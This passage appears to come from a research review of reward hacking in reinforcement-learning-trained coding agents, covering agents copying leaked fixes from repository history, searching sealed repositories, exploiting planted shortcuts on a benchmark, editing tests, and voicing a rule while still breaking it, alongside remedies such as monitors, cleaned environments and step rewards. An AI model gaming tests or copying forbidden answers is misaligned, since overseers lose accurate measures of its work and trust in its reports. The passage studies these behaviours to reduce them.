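Rewarded copying cannot exceed all copying, so p is at most 0.1233/0.4284, or about 29%. The bracket therefore lies between 0.31 and 0.43. The bracket was about 0.04 for attempts in which Ye and colleagues' agent wrote and ran its own checks, so copying was reinforced at least seven times as strongly by this measure. The comparison is rough because the Maco-RL figures pool easy and hard tasks, and because the team used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that multiplies the same bracket by a different positive factor.

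The difficulty of the tasks helps explain why copying made up so much of the success. When the team screened the feature tasks with another Qwen model, that model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. On such a task, the agent would learn nothing from a group of attempts unless one of them copied the answer, in which case it would learn to copy.

Two more teams report the pattern without giving rates. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 bugs that other researchers had inserted into working public code. The original code was therefore the answer, and the agent sometimes retrieved it from the repository's history or the internet. After the team blocked both sources, reinforcement learning still raised the share of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%, so the agent did not need the shortcut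 to improve.

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) reports that agents looked for published fixes in unrestricted pilot runs. The paper distinguishes leaked solutions from exploits of the verifier. The two need different repairs because stricter tests would catch some bad code that passes by accident but would still accept a correct fix the agent had copied.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

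If an agent copies an answer only because it is there, removing the answer solves the problem. Gui tested whether finished models still search for a published fix when they can't find one. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. They could read the code and plan a repair but not change anything. Gui removed all later versions from the repositories and blocked the network, so no search for the published fix could succeed.

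Gui counts three kinds of search, in order of seriousness: looking for versions later than the bug, digging through Git's internal storage for material that is no longer listed, and searching the rest of the machine. Browsing the ordinary history does not count, and neither does recalling a fix from memory. The paper lists which kinds appeared on each task instead of giving rates. For the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, these lists give the following counts:

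| Model | Tasks with a search in at least one of three runs (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |

For one task about the build system, the counts leave out queries about installed packages, which Gui considers normal work. If every run of a model were equally likely to include a search, four tasks out of ten would correspond to about 16% of runs, and nine out of ten to about 54%.

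Some of the remaining searches may also be legitimate. Listing the installed libraries counts as the most serious kind, but a programmer working on FFmpeg might do it to see what the code can use. Looking up how the project later solved a problem is also common practice, and is cheating only if the task forbids it. The counts are more reliable for comparing models, since all nine had the same tools and instructions.

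The models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label to a file format. In one attempt at an FFmpeg bug, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried several ways to obtain it, failed, and then worked out a repair from the code. In cases like this, the agent has kept the honest route and added a shortcut that it takes when diagnosis gets difficult. A developer who checked the agent's workflow only on easy bugs would see it follow the demonstrated plan and would miss the shortcut.

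### Shortcuts that the agent is free to ignore

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on data-analysis tasks that contain planted shortcuts but can also be done honestly. The agent writes a prediction program and repeatedly improves its score on a public test set. The researchers then score the program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

In one task, each row of data comes from some source, such as a particular device, and the value to predict is

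value = part that depends on the measurements + fixed offset of the source + noise

The measurements account for about 40% of the variation, the device offsets for another 40%, and noise for the rest. A program can legitimately learn the effect of the measurements, which applies to any device. But the same devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can also look up each device's past values and account for up to 80% of the variation. The hidden test set contains only new devices, which have no past values to look up. In a second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training rows. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so any real gain in the public score must come from fitting that test set.

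Seven agents made 1,258 attempts, half of them with an added rule against relying on leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources. Two language models judged each attempt. The table gives the average percentage they labelled as reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
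| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The figures with the rule are more informative, because without it agents were told to get the lowest error but not that the program would have to handle new devices, so using a device's past values could be a reasonable choice. The judges also counted programs whose code looked clean but whose scores collapsed on the hidden test, so an agent could meet this definition of reward hacking without intending to. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its attempts recorded no experiments. Among the attempts that recorded any, the rate was 46.8%.

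Both judges found reward hacking in 681 attempts. In 59.3% of these, the agent identified the shortcut in its text or questioned whether the method was valid. It described the shortcut as a successful method in 42.7% of the 681 attempts, and in 16.6% it questioned the method's validity but submitted the program anyway.

The rule changed what the agents wrote more than what they did. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of attempts at the same task in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, agents presented the shortcut as a success in 36.6% of attempts, down from 55.5%, and called it invalid or questionable in 26.5%, up from 9.7%. A restriction can therefore change an agent's reasoning without changing its work, and someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that the agent had accepted the rule.

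In a smaller trial, the researchers also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Among attempts with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% involved reward hacking, compared with 55.6% without this request. Narrower prohibitions may work better. In preliminary runs on another benchmark, where an agent trains a small language model, agents cheated in none of the four runs whose instructions ruled out particular cheats, such as training on the test data, but in four of the five runs where the researchers had deleted those rules. The runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, so these results are only suggestive.

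### Where the shortcut comes from

These cases show that coding agents take shortcuts, but not whether reinforcement learning is responsible. It may have created the habit or amplified one already in the demonstrations. Or any capable model may use an answer available in its environment, however it was trained.

The difference between creating a habit and amplifying one is a matter of degree. Reinforcement learning can readily reinforce a behaviour that appears in one attempt in a thousand, even though a person who read a few dozen trajectories beforehand would probably not have seen it. If a habit was this rare after imitation and common later, it makes sense to say that reinforcement learning created it.

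The explanations predict different results if researchers test the same model at several points, always in an environment that contains the answer:

| Explanation | After imitation | After reinforcement learning with answers exposed | After reinforcement learning without exposed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning creates the habit | Almost never copies | Often copies | Almost never copies |
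| Reinforcement learning amplifies an imitated habit | Sometimes copies | Often copies | Sometimes copies, perhaps less than before |
| Any capable model takes an available answer | Often copies | Often copies | Often copies |

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create a shortcut comes from outside software. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an Olmo model on train puzzles with different verifiers, and only the copy with the weaker verifier learned to exploit it. Gui argues that coding agents learn to search for fixes by training in environments that leak them. The searches continue in a sealed environment, which fits this view because a model that was often rewarded for searching might well keep doing it where it no longer works.

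Other training histories could explain this result equally well. A model could have learned to search by imitating another model that did so. Its training text could also have described the loophole, which developers have discussed publicly since 2025. In one of Gui's trajectories, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository, so the fix might still be present. A model could learn this about benchmarks from ordinary text. Gui did not test any model before its reinforcement learning.

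The usual way of collecting demonstrations makes the second explanation plausible. *From Patches to Trajectories* describes how developers often keep a teacher model's attempts if the repair passes the tests. A copied fix passes them too. Some demonstrations also come from models trained with reinforcement learning. Xiaomi used its own specialised models to generate the fine-tuning examples for MiMo-V2-Flash, and the Alibaba team alternates reinforcement learning with training the agent to imitate its own successful attempts. A copied fix that gets past the safeguards in such a system becomes a demonstration. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the copied fixes in a set of demonstrations, removing them, and training again.

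The pattern recurs often, which supports the third explanation. Teams at Xiaomi, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba all encountered it when answers were accessible. But these cases are less independent than they look, because the first three involved Qwen models, which may have learned the habit in their original training. Differences between models also count against the idea that access to answers is enough to cause the pattern. With identical tools and tasks, the models in Gui's test searched on between zero and nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks.

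The environment still affects how often a given model takes a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues found that the overall shortcut rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, possibly because more data makes it easier to find a pattern honestly. Shortcut-taking therefore probably depends on both the model's training and its environment.

None of these studies reports the rate of copying immediately after demonstration fine-tuning, which would best distinguish between the explanations. The Maco-RL and Agent Lightning teams applied reinforcement learning directly to released models, so even a rate from the start of their runs would reflect an unknown mix of earlier training. Gui and Prasad and colleagues tested only finished models. Xiaomi shows a curve for Qwen3-32B but doesn't state the rates or describe what the model had imitated.

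A developer who uses both stages could obtain this figure with little extra work, because the fine-tuned model produces the first batch of attempts in a reinforcement learning run before any update. Du and colleagues used such early attempts to count ordinary working habits. The batch would have to be large, however. If the fine-tuned model copies a fix in one attempt out of a thousand, a batch of 256 attempts has a 77% chance of containing no examples. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

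## Attempts to make demonstrated constraints last

Besides using the KL penalty and reminders of the plan, developers have tried to stop forbidden shortcuts by blocking them, training on material that condemns them, and changing the reward. To learn whether any of these remedies keeps an agent following restrictions on its methods when it is rewarded for results, researchers must count violations after reinforcement learning, in a setting where the agent could still commit them.

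### Closing the route during training

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) blocked two Git commands during both stages of training, then allowed them afterward. The commands display a project's history, and agents had used them to look for the published fix. The researchers first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on successful repairs by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. A repair that passed every test earned a reward of 1, or 0.5 if the agent ran out of time, steps or tokens before submitting it. An agent that tried a blocked command during this second stage received a message telling it to use something else.

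The researchers tested the model on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, both with the commands blocked and with them available. When the commands were available, they also flagged attempts in which the model tried to find the fix.

| Model | Solved, commands blocked | Solved, commands available | Flagged attempts | Success rate of flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
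| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

The agent solved slightly fewer bugs when the commands worked, although an agent skilled at finding published fixes should have solved more. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of exposure to the exploit in training, which left it bad at using the exploit and made its attempts less effective than ordinary debugging.

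The numbers only partly support this. If the agent made one attempt per bug, 16 of the 28 flagged attempts after reinforcement learning succeeded (57%), as did 276 of the other 472 (58.5%), so searching for the fix made little visible difference. The bracket in the push formula would be 16/292 − 12/208, or about −0.003, so an outcome reward would have done little to strengthen or weaken the search. However, this comparison pools easy and hard bugs. If the agent searched mainly when a bug was hard, a 57% success rate could mean that searching helped. The three-point drop amounts to 15 bugs, and two runs of the same agent can easily differ by that much.

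The result is weak evidence of a retained constraint. After imitation, the agent still tried to look up the fix in 51 attempts, which it would not have done if it had learned not to. The fall from 51 to 28 is hard to attribute to chance, so reinforcement learning probably discouraged the search. But a refused command wastes a step whatever the reason, so the agent would have learned to avoid a broken command in the same way. It may have learned that these commands do not work rather than that it should not copy the fix.

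Continuing the reinforcement learning with the commands available would help separate the two explanations. An agent that was merely unfamiliar with the exploit would get better at it and use it more, while an agent with a lasting constraint would adopt it slowly or not at all. Song and colleagues did not run this experiment and do not report how many of the flagged attempts found a fix.

### Teaching that shortcuts are wrong

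*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi tried to teach the restriction directly by turning cases of reward hacking from early experiments into training examples. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that turn, and continues with actions based on the task it was given. The original mistake stays recognisable, so the examples show the model how to recover after starting to break a rule, which flawless demonstrations would not.

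The company added these examples to mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. It says they improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

Xiaomi also cleaned the training environments. It removed later versions of the code, leftover patches, build logs and caches that might reveal a solution, and it restricted network access. A separate agent then searched for remaining leaks, and the company repeated the cleaning until the agent found none. During reinforcement learning, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for both MiMo-V2.6 models. The comparable rate in the early Maco-RL run was about 12% on feature tasks.

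No published run separates the effect of the examples from the effect of the cleaning. A model that never saw the examples might also stay below 2% if there is almost nothing to copy. The restriction also seems incomplete, since MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched for published fixes on several tasks in Gui's sealed repositories. But Gui counted unsuccessful searches, while Xiaomi's grader checked for evidence that an attempt depended on a leaked or external answer, so the two results are not directly comparable.

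Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models on written statements of the rule. They generated 49,152 documents from a fictional world in which using shortcuts to pass tests counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on these documents during mid-training, then applied ordinary instruction tuning, followed by 500 GRPO updates on 1,461 hard programming problems.

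The reward came mainly from a test program that a submission could manipulate. The researchers also ran a stricter check that did not affect the reward. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known exploit, passed the test program and failed the stricter check. Confirmed hacks emerged in all four models, although later and less often in the smallest Qwen model. The researchers show the rates only as curves.

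Telling a model that a shortcut is wrong therefore did not keep it from learning the shortcut under a reward that favoured it. But the documents also described the exploits, so this is not a clean test of the remedy. Hu and colleagues used the documents to give the models knowledge, not to restrain them. That knowledge seems to have mattered, because two of the models rarely passed even the weak check when the researchers trained them with the same reinforcement learning but without the documents. A fair test of the condemnation would compare these documents with others that describe the same exploits neutrally.

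In a separate experiment, the researchers described the exploits in the instructions, which ranged from a request to use them to a prohibition. The prohibitions delayed reward hacking and reduced it modestly, but did not prevent it.

The models could still state the rule they were breaking. After training under one of the prohibitions, the smallest Qwen model correctly identified the exploits as reward hacks in its answers to factual questions. When the researchers asked about its own use of them, it often described them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Asking a model whether something is forbidden is therefore a poor test of whether a restriction has survived, and the developer has to look at what the model does.

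### Penalising the way a reward was earned

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team says shortcuts arise either because the environment leaks information or leaves the tests editable, or because the agent seeks outside help. After removing later versions of the code and disabling the network for tasks that did not need it, the team reviewed attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts succeeded.

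| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changes the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fits the repair to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searches the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looks up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieves a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

From these figures, the bracket in the push formula is about −0.02 for changing the tests and +0.02 for retrieving a solution. In this hardened environment, the outcome reward slightly favours following the rule "do not change the tests" but pushes against a rule not to copy solutions. The estimates pool different tasks, and an agent may change the tests mainly when it is already stuck. Still, they suggest that hardening an environment can remove the pressure to break one rule while leaving the pressure to break another.

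The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that examined the full record of every attempt and penalised suspicious ways of obtaining information. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new kinds of shortcut, and the team updated the monitor to cover what it found. The table compares results for a model trained without the monitor and one trained with it, averaged over three sets of software tasks. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

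| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The table shows that the penalty had a large effect. Without the monitor, about two in five successes involved a flagged shortcut, and with it fewer than one in a hundred did. The table compares two training runs, so it does not show how often the model took shortcuts before reinforcement learning.

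The total pass rate was nearly eight points lower with the monitor. A developer who compared the two models only by pass rate would have chosen the one that cheated. The monitored model also does not seem to have become better at honest repair. Its unflagged attempts succeeded about 61% of the time, compared with 65% for the unmonitored model. It produced more unflagged solutions because it made many more unflagged attempts. However, the unmonitored model's honest attempts may have been mostly on easier bugs, which would raise its success rate.

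The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts during training and to count them afterwards. The fall to 1.3% therefore shows that the model mostly stopped doing what the monitor flags. The team reports no separate measure, such as having programmers read a random sample of attempts, to check whether the model stopped taking shortcuts in general.

Xiaomi's grading model distinguishes more finely between bad attempts. On most coding tasks, it compares all the attempts at one problem and sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, giving each passing attempt an advantage of +0.5 (this version does not divide by the spread of the rewards). If the model confirms that one of the four copied a leaked answer, only three successes remain. The copied attempt's advantage falls to −0.375, and the advantage of each of the other three rises to +0.625.

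Lesser faults reduce an advantage without reversing it. The grader ranks the passing attempts by quality and gives each a factor f between 0 and 1:

new advantage = λ × f × old advantage

where λ keeps the total advantage of the successes unchanged. If one of the four passing repairs gets a factor of 0.5 and the others get 1, λ is 2/1.75, or about 1.14. The poor repair then has an advantage of +0.29 and the others +0.57. Training still makes the poor repair more likely, but only half as strongly.

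Auditors at Xiaomi compared agents trained with and without this grading. Under pressure to pass more tests, the agents without it increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation and made changes beyond what the task asked for. The agents with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the requested scope. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward for passing tests can erode a restriction such as "leave unrelated code alone", and that grading the code itself can help preserve it. Xiaomi does not report how often these behaviors occurred or say whether earlier demonstrations had taught the restriction.

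### Rewarding each step

A developer can also reward the steps themselves. In an early study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. On school mathematics problems, outcome feedback produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps and needed less labelling. The researchers needed feedback on steps, or a learned reward model that imitated it, to get correct reasoning. Their best results lowered the rate of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

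The second improvement is much larger than the first, which fits the idea that rewarding correct answers constrains the reasoning behind them only to a limited extent. But Uesato and colleagues checked whether steps were correct, not whether they followed a demonstrated plan, so a valid shortcut that departed from the plan would still satisfy their criterion.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for matching an expert. They cut each expert solution into steps and turn nearly every step into a separate exercise. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes some private reasoning, and then gives its own next step. Its reward is

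similarity = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's step, and M is the length of the text they share, in matching blocks that appear in the same order. Identical steps score 1 and steps with nothing in common score 0. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

The private reasoning does not affect the score, so the model is free to reach the step in its own way. It has much less freedom over the plan, because every exercise begins from a point the expert reached. The researchers found that results improved when they also gave the model the title of the expert's next step, so that it only had to carry out a subgoal already chosen for it.

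They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The table gives average scores on four sets of competition and university-level problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Outcome reward | 24.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 17.4% |
| Similarity reward for whole solutions | 25.9% |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6% |
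| Similarity reward for each step, then outcome reward | 28.3% |

Imitation made this model worse, and outcome-based reinforcement learning recovered little of the loss. Rewarding each step worked better, and a later stage with an outcome reward improved results slightly more. For software repair, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model using 5,000 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored only the commands. Training raised the model's success rate from 5.8% to 14.8% when it was given the files it had to change. Another team's model, trained by imitation from the same starting point, reached 8.4%.

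The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether a plan lasts, because the outcome reward replaces the step reward partway through training. But Deng and colleagues measured only accuracy afterwards. Calculating the similarity score on unseen problems before and after the final stage would have shown whether the model still took the expert's steps when it was no longer rewarded for them.

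### Rewards that fix the wrong thing

A step reward can be gamed or fail to capture a restriction. Suppose the expert's next action is "edit src/parser.py" and the agent writes "edit tests/parser.py", which breaks the rule against changing the tests. A character-by-character comparison finds 16 matching characters, and doubling that and dividing by the commands' combined length of 38 gives a score of 0.84. The score is high because it measures text similarity, even though changing one word can break a rule. GRPO would discourage the forbidden edit if the agent's other attempts matched the expert better, but would encourage it if they matched worse.

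The Qwen team saw a reward for quality fail in another way, with models learning to write longer and longer code when a judge scored their web pages from screenshots and source code. Training with a judge that operated the pages in a browser led to higher test scores and kept code length stable. This supports rewarding what the work does rather than how it looks, but the team expects any fixed reward to lose its value as models improve.

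Rewarding a model for following a whole plan can also rule out better plans. In the circuit experiment of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the model learned valid macro steps that let it solve problems too long for the demonstrated method. Under a similarity reward, a macro step would usually score below the single step in the demonstration. A bug-fixing agent would likewise lose reward for reproducing and diagnosing a bug in one script, even if the script did both well. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps.

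This objection is much weaker against a reward that enforces only the restriction. A penalty for changing the tests leaves the agent free to choose everything else about the repair. Similarly, an auxiliary reward for usable reasoning encourages the model to depend on its written steps without specifying what they are. The developer has to decide in advance which parts of the demonstrations are rules and which are just one way of working, because the demonstrations don't show the difference by themselves.

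### Removing the temptation

Cleaning the environment avoids both problems because it adds nothing to the reward and does not constrain the plan. It also prevents training from reinforcing a successful shortcut. However, it does not test whether the agent is willing to copy a published fix, since an agent that never finds one in training has no chance to copy it.

The difference is unimportant if the agent will always work behind the same barrier, because the barrier enforces the rule. Code review can also partly enforce it. Hu and colleagues found that asking coding agents to inspect and revise their own work reduced the number of hacks they delivered, although most of the agents still produced some. A separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions.

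The difference matters when the agent moves to an environment with other gaps. Cleaning makes a restriction easy to follow, but the push formula then predicts no consistent pressure to keep it. Any tendency learned through imitation can drift unnoticed while violations are impossible. To measure it, a developer has to make the shortcut available again in a controlled test and count the agent's attempts to use it, both after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues made that comparison, but only for one model and one kind of shortcut, and after demonstrations in which a barrier enforced the rule rather than the teachers' own restraint.
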